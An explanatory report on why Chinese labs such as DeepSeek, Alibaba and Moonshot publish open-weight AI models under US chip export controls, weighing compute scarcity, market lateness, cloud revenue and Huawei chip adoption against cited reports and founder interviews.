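# Chinese labs' open-weight models and the US chip restrictions

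## The chip controls and the explanations for open weights

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change the model. Chinese speakers usually call this "open source", although the labs mostly don't publish their training data. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers use it through an app or through an API, a paid service that other companies' software can connect to. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have become the main publishers of strong open-weight models. In the same years, the United States has restricted these labs' access to the chips such models depend on.

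These chip controls began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, restricted sales to China of advanced chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips, at that time Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which pass data between chips more slowly. BIS restricted those too in 2023, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

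Since then Washington has both loosened and tightened its controls. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it moved the stronger H200 to case-by-case review, on conditions listed in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). On November 16 it turned to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Data centers in third countries must now identify the users behind such contracts, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A day later, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China.

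A lab needs compute, meaning chips and the capacity they provide, for training and serving. Training produces the model's weights and ends after weeks or months. Serving, which means answering users with the finished model, continues for as long as people use it and grows with their number. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, borrow a comparison from the commentator Amit Kumar, in which training draws on a stock of chips and serving on a flow. A lab can accumulate chips for one large training run, but a mass-market product can need ten to a hundred times as many chips for serving as for training.

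### How publishing weights could help a lab short of chips

A lab with a closed model must serve every user on chips it owns or rents. Once it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines and sell access, and their customers don't use the lab's chips. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other people have paid for.

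Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, uses 7,000 to serve users and 3,000 to train new models, and earns $100 million a year from serving. If it publishes its weights and half of the demand moves to other hosts, serving takes only 3,500 chips, which leaves 6,500 for training. The lab also loses $50 million a year in revenue, since under a permissive license the hosts don't have to pay it. If no demand moves, the lab still has 3,000 chips for training and gains nothing. If it was already turning users away, the hosts may pick up only those users. The lab then keeps its revenue and still needs 7,000 chips for serving, so its model reaches more people but it gains no extra chips for training.

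Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, was in roughly that last position in July 2026. It unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 17 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights by July 27, while continuing to sell its own subscriptions and API access. Chan expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer the model. He told Scientific American that Chinese labs talk about their lack of compute "all the time" and that it makes open weights more attractive, but he did not think it fully explained them. His caution is supported by Moonshot's release of the Kimi K2 weights a year earlier, which shows that its policy began before the surge in demand of July 2026.

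Kotasthane and colleagues go further and call the shortage of serving compute "at most, a secondary factor". They point out that Chinese cloud providers have idle capacity, and that older or export-compliant chips handle ordinary serving well enough. They also note that Alibaba, which has the largest stock of AI chips in China, has published the most models, while start-ups with far fewer chips often tried to sell closed access first. Meta, which faced no chip restrictions, also released the weights of its Llama models.

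*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that data centers in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were running at 20 to 30% of capacity. This idle capacity is a weak argument against Chan, because a lab with a closed model has to rent those chips to use them, whereas the chips' owners can run a model with published weights at their own risk. Outside hosting helps most when there is a surplus of chips in one place and a shortage in another. The comparison between companies is harder to answer, though Alibaba has weakened it by keeping its largest models closed in 2026, as one would expect of a company that can serve its own users.

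Publication may also save chips earlier, during research. Labs spend much of their compute on experiments, and labs that work in secret repeat one another's. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, says Chinese labs avoid this through "shared artifacts", starting from models that their rivals have already released. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China and founder of the lab 01.AI, compares it to a study group whose members never meet. Luong gives the example of DeepSeek, which took a Qwen model from Alibaba, trained it on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and obtained a small model that by DeepSeek's account beats OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek did not have to pay for the initial training on huge amounts of text, the most expensive stage, because Alibaba had already done it.

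This explains well why Chinese labs gain as a group, but less well why any one of them would publish its own models. A lab can study its rivals' published models whether or not it releases its own, so it would have an incentive to use their work and keep its own private. US labs can also read the published work. A lab must therefore have some other reason to publish, such as reputation or the customers that a popular model brings.

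Open weights also help the makers of domestic chips, the AI chips that Chinese companies design. Programmers have written most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which ties that code to Nvidia's hardware. Huawei, whose Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative, therefore has to make popular models run well on Ascend and find buyers willing to switch. Its engineers can adapt an open model to Ascend themselves, whereas they would need the lab's help to adapt a closed one. Every buyer of an Ascend chip then has a strong model to run on it. Yanjun Wu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sums up DeepSeek's approach as "compensating hardware with software, acquiring users through open source, and ecosystem priority".

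The signs of this are modest so far. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere on the continent. However, Kotasthane and colleagues use an estimate that a Huawei Ascend chip reaches only about 60% of the H100's performance in serving models, and they see China's export strength in energy and data-center infrastructure rather than in chips. A lab that publishes its weights gains only later, if the domestic chips it can buy improve as a result.

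Finally, free models spread Chinese technology and lower the prices that US labs can charge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on API sales to help pay for their next models. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that a free alternative limits what anyone will pay for the US models as long as it is good enough for most business uses, even if it is not better. With less revenue, the US labs can buy less compute, and their lead narrows. A Chinese lab that cannot catch up by adding chips might hope to slow the leaders in this way.

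In January 2026, according to Luong, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on a composite of benchmarks. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, to nearly 30% within about a year. Yet US chatbots still drew 93% of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues concede that businesses still pay premium prices for the best American models. A lab could also undercut its rivals with a cheap closed model. Open weights add competition among hosts, which pushes the price toward the cost of running the model, for Chinese and American labs alike.

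### Explanations that need no shortage of chips

A company that enters a market late has reasons to give its product away even if it has all the chips it wants, because it needs to attract attention and engineers and win customers' trust. In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would "very likely be irrational" for its owner, but that laggards might do it to stir things up. In August 2025, after the release of Kimi K2, he described openness as partly a conviction and partly a market tactic. He said it did not improve the base model but brought in customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on K2.

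The chip controls were in force on both dates, so they cannot by themselves explain the change of mind. Between those dates, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and the model won worldwide attention. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues cite this reversal as an example of the pressure that successful open models put on everyone else. They add that researchers at the labs see publication as a way to gain credibility abroad. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has likewise said that publication earns respect.

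The rewards can be large. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab that made its name with widely downloaded models, raised $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day, according to Luong. Open weights also ease a more practical concern about trust, since a foreign company that will not send its data to China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Some of the concern remains because the company cannot tell from the weights what went into the training, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American.

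Some companies outside China also release open weights, despite having unrestricted access to chips. Mistral in France publishes weights, and the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab released its first model openly in July 2026. Their example shows that being late can be reason enough to release weights. The chip controls may still matter in China, because they may help keep Chinese labs late. Lee says of the Chinese labs, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." If scarce compute is part of the reason they cannot win, then lateness and the chip controls overlap as explanations.

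The other rival explanation is that training in China costs so little that labs lose little by giving their models away. Lee puts Chinese companies' spending on training at under a tenth of that of the top American companies, for models 90 to 95% as capable. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1 on 512 H800 chips. Such figures leave out a great deal, above all the research and failed attempts before the final run. The R1 figure is also a poor guide to 2026. Kotasthane and colleagues, who cite it, put the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million, which few start-ups can write off. Even if a lab can afford to give its model away, low costs don't explain why it would do so when it could sell access and keep the profit.

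Part of the saving comes from efficient design. Many Chinese labs use the mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each query activates only a fraction of the model's parameters. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. Developers outside China had already used the method, but Luong and Meinhardt et al. both link its spread in China to the shortage of compute, which would make cheap training partly a result of the chip controls.

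The share of the saving that comes from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is disputed. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic described distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He objected to covert copying on an industrial scale, not to distillation as such, which labs commonly use to make smaller models out of their own large ones.

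Some of the public evidence comes from the models' behavior. K3 has identified itself as Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. A study cited by Kotasthane and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more alike in how they use tools than some Claude models are to each other. The training data therefore probably included Claude's outputs, but these could have come from the web, which contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. The findings also don't show how much those outputs contributed to the models' performance. Knowing this would only partly explain why labs release open weights, because distillation lowers the cost of developing a model, and so of giving it away, but doesn't provide a motive for doing so.

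### Two American reports and the record of earlier forecasts

*Beyond DeepSeek*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and DigiChina project, finds no single cause for the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues examined Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, along with the models' licenses, download figures and Chinese policy documents. They conclude that many different organizations drive the open-weight movement, that limited compute has pushed them toward efficient designs, and that government support has played a substantial part but is not "the sole determinant". They reserve judgment on whether the companies can make money from open-weight models.

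The paper's strongest data is on how far the models have spread. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for open models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. Of the new models that developers adapted from existing ones and uploaded there in September 2025, 63% were based on Chinese models. Downloads do not measure use, as the paper acknowledges, and no central record shows who runs a model once it is public. The paper's account of motives relies on what developers say and on each company's circumstances, which is reasonable evidence but not enough to show which motives matter most.

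Luong focuses more on what openness does for China than on how it began. The paper describes two feedback loops. In the first, developers adopt open models, improve them and share the improvements. In the second, factories and logistics companies use small models, and the resulting data improves the next models. US chip controls affect the first loop through training but hardly affect the second, because small models do not need the most advanced chips. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China chose this approach or adapted to necessity.

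Luong has good data for the first loop. The research group Epoch AI counted 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while American ones grew from 213 to 622. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by the end of 2025. Luong offers much less evidence for the second loop, mainly a set of government plans and examples such as a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut repair rates by 20%. The timing of the growth also doesn't establish its cause. The US introduced the chip controls in October 2022 and ChatGPT came out in November, so a rise that began then could equally be a response to scarcity or to a new market.

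CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a Washington think tank's review of the controls of 2022 to 2024, describes their purpose as trapping China in a "technological cul-de-sac". That has not happened. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though it trailed Claude Fable 5. But Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, one of the chips that the controls are meant to keep from China, and had used others in Thailand. If so, K3 is weaker evidence of what a lab can do within the limits. The chip shortage has also continued. Beijing decided in July 2026 to let its companies buy some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

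The Congressional Research Service fared better in September 2025. It listed computing capacity in third countries among the things still open to Chinese companies, and BIS issued its rule against that fourteen months later. It also observed that Beijing tends to restrict foreign suppliers as its own companies become more capable. Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits this pattern. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China allowed the first deliveries only in August 2026, under its own import licenses, and that most of what each buyer could purchase had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing's own restrictions therefore cause some of the scarcity in Chinese labs.

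Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that government support for open weights might not last, and that a serious accident or security threat could end it quickly. Their doubt was justified, although there has been no sudden reversal. In July 2026 Xi Jinping was still calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai. That same month the Financial Times reported that regulators were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should keep downloading Chinese weights freely, and Beijing has since proposed export rules.

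## DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng's reasons for publishing

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has twice explained at length why his company gives its models away, both times while the chip controls were in force. Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and funded all of DeepSeek's work until 2026. He first explained his reasons in a July 2024 interview with Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives in English. He did so again in a four-hour meeting with investors on May 20, 2026, the minutes of which leaked in July. Between the interview and the meeting, DeepSeek became famous and took outside money for the first time.

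### The 2024 interview

Waves asked Liang why a company would innovate and then publish the results for rivals to copy. He answered that secrecy protects a lead in such a disruptive technology only temporarily, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection was its team, which learns from each project and can develop new ideas while others copy its earlier work. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, he said, and researchers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI had, he said it would not, because a strong technical ecosystem had to come first.

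Liang brought up the chip ban in his next answer, which was about fundraising. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had just been talking about open source, but he did not present it as a way around the ban. The closest he came was to say that Nvidia's lead rests on a whole Western technical community, and that Chinese chip projects struggle because they lack such a community. That could be an argument for publishing models, but Liang used it to argue that Chinese labs should invent instead of imitate.

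Liang may have preferred to describe a necessity as a conviction, so the interview doesn't rule out scarcity as one of his reasons. It does show that DeepSeek had little to lose by publishing, because it had a hedge fund behind it, no outside investors to satisfy and no consumer business to protect. Few other Chinese labs were in that position, and Liang's cultural reasons may not apply to them.

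Liang could not change US export rules, so he tried to make up for limited compute by improving efficiency. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model structures and training methods were weaker. They also learned less from their data and might need twice as much of it. Processing the extra data would double the compute again, to four times as much for the same result. On that estimate, 10,000 chips in a Chinese lab do the work of 2,500 in a leading lab abroad. If the Chinese lab also has only a quarter as many chips as its rival, it has a sixteenth of the effective compute.

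DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, shows how much memory such work can save. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the whole conversation so far. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, the model stores numbers for every past token, with a separate set for each of its many "attention heads", the components that draw information from earlier tokens. In long conversations these numbers fill the chip's memory and limit how many users it can serve at once. V2 uses a design called multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed record per token and reconstructs each head's numbers from it. According to Waves, this cut memory use to between 5 and 13% of the usual method's. The same memory can then hold roughly eight to twenty times as many conversations.

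V2 also used a mixture-of-experts design, which reduced computation. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the price of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said this still left a small profit. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their prices, which surprised Liang because he believed their costs were much higher.

### What Liang told investors in 2026

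The leaked record of the investor meeting calls for more caution. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes when they leaked. DeepSeek has still not authenticated the transcript. The fullest English text is Wu's, in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. It follows a Chinese version that Tencent's news service sorted by topic, so the order of the conversation is lost. One line in it lists "not open-sourcing" among DeepSeek's acts of restraint. This contradicts everything else Liang says on the subject, and Wu suspects a transcription error. 36Kr's English version overstates the fundraising sums tenfold. DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang put in 20 billion.

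Still, there are reasons to take the minutes seriously. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats them as genuine and says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. The versions also agree on the main points, although they may all come from one recording.

By 2026 his case for open source had become more commercial. He told the investors that he saw no benefit in closing a model and asked what ByteDance had gained by closing its own. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, but running the model as cheaply as DeepSeek does is very hard, so publication does not hurt revenue. He even hoped that others would deploy it. He also said that DeepSeek serves its customers the same model it publishes and does not keep a better version for itself. But his commitment was softer than in 2024. He thought DeepSeek would go on publishing and that its strongest model "may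 also be open-sourced".

DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under the permissive MIT license, so it earns its money through its API, from customers who would rather pay for the service than run the models themselves. In February 2025 it calculated that R1's API could bring in $562,027 on an average day, at a profit margin of 545%. Liang told investors that he prices the API to recover the cost of new equipment in about ten months. He mentioned business revenue of a few hundred million dollars for 2026, but only as a supposition. In the questions and answers that Momentum Works translated, he said API sales alone could support a listed company if research stalled.

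If outsiders struggle to match DeepSeek's costs, many customers will stay with DeepSeek, which will still have to serve them. This fits poorly with the idea that a lab publishes its weights to move users onto other companies' chips. Liang does not mention saving chips when he explains why he publishes. He could also control demand through pricing. He priced one model high at first because he feared too many users, and later cut the price to a quarter of that. In the long run he expected demand, not compute, to limit sales to businesses.

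Liang did complain of scarcity in training and research. DeepSeek decides how large a model to build based on the chips it has. According to Zhang, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang said the largest US models use roughly 800 billion parameters for each token, while China's most advanced use tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of the American size even if it spent all its new money on compute. A lab with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments, so its researchers learn more slowly. For these reasons, he attributed every difference between China and the US, including the difference in talent, to compute.

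That is an overstatement, even by Liang's own account. In the same meeting, he said that DeepSeek trailed in high-quality labeled data, mainly because the US labs had started earlier, and that the pace of catching up "isn't set by money or cards" (chips). He also attributed the compute shortage to both the US restrictions and China's lower investment, so a Chinese lab with unrestricted access to Nvidia's products would still have less to spend on them.

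DeepSeek is also an imperfect example of a lab working within the chip controls. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei had allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the larger internet companies got. Liang explained that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". How many it has is unknown. In 2024 the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, far more than it had disclosed. If his guess was roughly right, DeepSeek developed R1 with considerably more compute than its public statements suggest, and its record is weaker evidence of what a lab publishes when chips are truly scarce.

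### How far behind, and with how much compute

In a single passage of Wu's text, Liang gives three different estimates of how far DeepSeek trails: six to twelve months, twelve to eighteen months, and two years. He also says that DeepSeek reached that position with a twentieth of America's compute. In the minutes that Zhang saw, the estimate is twelve to eighteen months. Liang aimed to shorten the lag to between three and six months.

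Most outside measures suggest that the best Chinese models are already within or close to that range. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares the date a model's weights came out with the release date of the first public closed model to reach the same score on a composite index. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on this measure when it appeared. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows daily until a better open model arrives. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026.

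The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized the analysis in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The UK's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

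These figures don't show that Liang was wrong. Raschka and Epoch AI track whichever open model is best at the time, which in December was Moonshot's. The figures all cover models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that US labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The trend could also reverse. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

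The figure of one-twentieth is harder to check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Liang's twenty to one makes more sense as a comparison between DeepSeek and a leading US lab. China divides its chips among more labs, so the ratio between labs can exceed the ratio between countries, and some of DeepSeek's shortage comes from competition at home. Liang himself complained that the US has perhaps three companies building foundation models and China "far too many".

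### Huawei's chips and the open serving code

Liang did say that the chip controls directly affect which hardware Chinese labs use. If he could buy Nvidia chips normally, he said, domestic chips would have a hard time replacing them, but the restrictions force everyone to use domestic ones. He predicted that within a year the facts would disprove the belief that domestic chips are hard to work with. He thought Huawei's 950 supernode, which links many Ascend chips into one large computer, could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in both performance and price. He also said that it takes four Huawei chips to equal one from Nvidia. This is consistent with his claim about the supernode, which can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But Huawei lacked production capacity, and Liang thought the shortage might last through 2028.

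Epoch AI's research supports Liang's view on capacity. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. They think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because the export controls limit how it can expand. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship data center in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the US. Even if Liang is right that a Huawei supernode can match an Nvidia system, few Chinese labs will be able to get enough of these supernodes.

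So far DeepSeek has used Huawei's Ascend chips mainly to run finished models. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper report in which industry sources say DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend. Training is harder because the weights keep changing and thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. A finished model's weights stay fixed, and engineers can tune the software closely to one kind of chip.

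DeepSeek has published much of that tuning. On October 20, 2026, it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, for Nvidia and Ascend chips. It promised more code for future models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On December 1, it added the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model for paying customers on the Ascend 950.

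TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of that service. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports that each chip brought in 118 yuan (about $17) of revenue an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak API prices, before subtracting the cost of the chips and electricity.

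Caching accounts for much of the speed. When a user resends a long document or piece of code with a new question, DeepSeek reuses its earlier calculations. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026), an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that 97.2% of the input came from the cache, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens per request on average. A service whose users rarely resend the same text would be slower and earn less per chip. The figures also don't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia. That would require running the same workload on both.

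DeepInfer's code may matter more than the weights for China's independence from Nvidia. Because most AI software is written for Nvidia's CUDA, a company that downloads the weights to run on Ascend chips still needs engineers to rewrite the code that handles calculations, communication between chips and memory use. DeepInfer provides much of that code under a license that lets other companies use and change it. Caixin reports that Chinese companies can now run DeepSeek's models on their own Ascend chips with equal quality.

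Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese think tank CCID, told Cui that running models for customers on domestic chips could also free some high-end chips for developing new models. A lab would then have more capacity for training without losing customers to other hosts. He expects chip designers to benefit as well, since labs can now tell them, before they finish their next chip, which operations slow down a real service.

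DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek did not write it for Huawei alone. Zhong notes that it is incomplete, because DeepSeek has not fully released the software that shares the cache among many machines and spreads requests across them. The cache supplies 97% of the input, so that software probably accounts for much of the low cost that Liang told investors others would find hard to match.

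## Alibaba's Qwen: open models from a cloud company

DeepSeek earns its money from its own API, so a customer who downloads its weights and runs them elsewhere pays it nothing. Alibaba can still earn money from customers who download its Qwen models for free, because its cloud business, which it has been building since 2009, rents out the machines on which companies run AI models. If enough Qwen users rent computing from Alibaba, that revenue would be a reason to publish the models even without the US chip restrictions.

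### How a free model can sell cloud computing

Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud division, made most of this argument on Chinese state television on January 25, 2026, in a discussion translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. He said free models let companies try AI cheaply and build it into their own products. Those companies then need machines to run the models on, and Zhou called the use of models "tightly linked to cloud computing". According to his colleague Zhang Liang, customers with strong engineers rent computing power from Alibaba and install an open model themselves. Customers who can work with an API build on Alibaba's hosted models, and those with no technical staff buy finished products.

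Another guest, Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs, said his company relies on Qwen because it can adapt an open model and to some extent run it locally. He also described paying for tokens as an ordinary business cost and said Chinese models offer better value than foreign ones. Ecovacs seems to be the kind of customer Zhou had in mind, drawn in by openness and willing to pay for the service. But the program featured only satisfied users, so it doesn't show how many free users end up paying.

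The weak point in the argument is that a permissive license doesn't tie anyone to Alibaba's cloud. A company can run Qwen on its own machines or Amazon's. Zhou counted about 180,000 models that developers had derived from Qwen. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Alibaba put the number at over 300,000, with more than 3 billion downloads. Those figures show that the free models attract developers, but they don't measure how many of those developers rent computing from Alibaba.

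When the host asked what Alibaba wanted from open source, Zhou began with the public interest. He said advanced AI needs so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it, and that publishing models keeps those companies from being the only ones with the technology. He described the expense as a problem for small companies everywhere and didn't mention the US restrictions.

Two weeks earlier, Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, had given a more down-to-earth account in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He said that Qwen began publishing models on August 3, 2023, and that much of what followed happened by chance. The team used a 1.8-billion-parameter model for internal tests because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on its 7-billion-parameter one. Lin thought the small model was almost unusable, but a junior colleague persuaded him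 to publish it so that students without the chips for the larger model could finish their degrees.

Phone makers then asked for a model between the two sizes. Korean developers told Lin that Qwen understood no Korean, and the team added languages until Qwen3 covered 119 languages and dialects. Users also found faults the team had missed. For example, when Qwen's image editor removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. The team fixed this after developers complained.

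Lin described a research team with a limited compute budget and graduate students whose labs lacked compute, but he didn't connect either shortage to the US chip controls. He was also recalling decisions more than two years old, and a junior colleague's kindness to students doesn't explain why Alibaba's management kept paying for free models. Lin came closer to explaining that when he said much of Qwen's work is tied to the varied needs of Alibaba's cloud customers.

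### Lin Junyang and Tang Jie at the AGI-Next summit

Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a meeting that Tsinghua University held with Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, in Beijing on January 10, 2026. In the closing panel, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question. He said that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation, while Qwen already used most of its compute to meet delivery demands. He put the chance at 20% and called even that "very optimistic".

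Delivery makes the gap in research compute larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose a Chinese lab has 100 units of compute and spends 80 on delivery, leaving 20 for research, while an American lab has 1,000 and spends 500 on research. The American lab has ten times as much compute overall and 25 times as much for research.

Publishing weights lets other companies take over some of the serving, which a lab in that position might want, though Lin didn't suggest it. He expected scarcity to make Chinese labs more inventive, because teams that cannot waste chips have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together. He hoped they might one day design models and chips together too, and regretted an earlier missed chance. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still use the Transformer architecture in three years, the time they needed to bring out a chip. He wouldn't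 say either way, and Transformers are still the standard. In a second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the moderator also asked whether the widening gap in compute frightened him. Lin replied that he cared more about whether Qwen's models were useful than whether they ranked first.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, was blunter about what open models had achieved. He thought the gap with the United States might still be widening, though some people took China's recent releases as a sign that it had pulled ahead. His reason was that American labs keep most of their models closed, while Chinese labs were publishing theirs "to make ourselves feel good". To Tang, success among open models was little evidence of how close Chinese labs were to the best closed ones. Later measurements put the lag at three or four months, but they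 can't fully settle his worry because they leave out whatever US labs haven't released. His warning is harder to dismiss as a rival's complaint because Zhipu publishes its own models too.

The panel spent little time comparing open and closed models. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, favored publishing models, code and knowledge, particularly for fields like healthcare and finance, where sensitive data has to stay on local machines. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that of ten tasks in an office worker's day, the best model might complete eight or nine and a weaker one five or six. Since the worker can't tell which ones the weaker model got wrong, someone has to check them all. Many American customers therefore pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly worse one costs $20 or $50. If Yao is right, a company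 that publishes its best model gives away the one customers pay most for.

### Closed, open and closed again

DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates Qwen-Max, Alibaba's top model line, to January 2025 and says Alibaba offered it only through its own app and API until August 2026. When Zhou and Lin praised openness on the company's behalf in January 2026, Alibaba was publishing many models but not its largest.

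In the spring Alibaba kept more of its models closed. Around the start of April it released three closed models within three days, according to Jordamøn (2026), who writes the newsletter AI Central. Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* lists them as an image generator, the multimodal model Qwen3.5-Omni, and Qwen3.6-Plus, which is for coding agents. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max were also closed. Alibaba had published the weights of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters in February, but the two Qwen3.6 models in Qwen's own list of open releases, both from April, are much smaller, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters.

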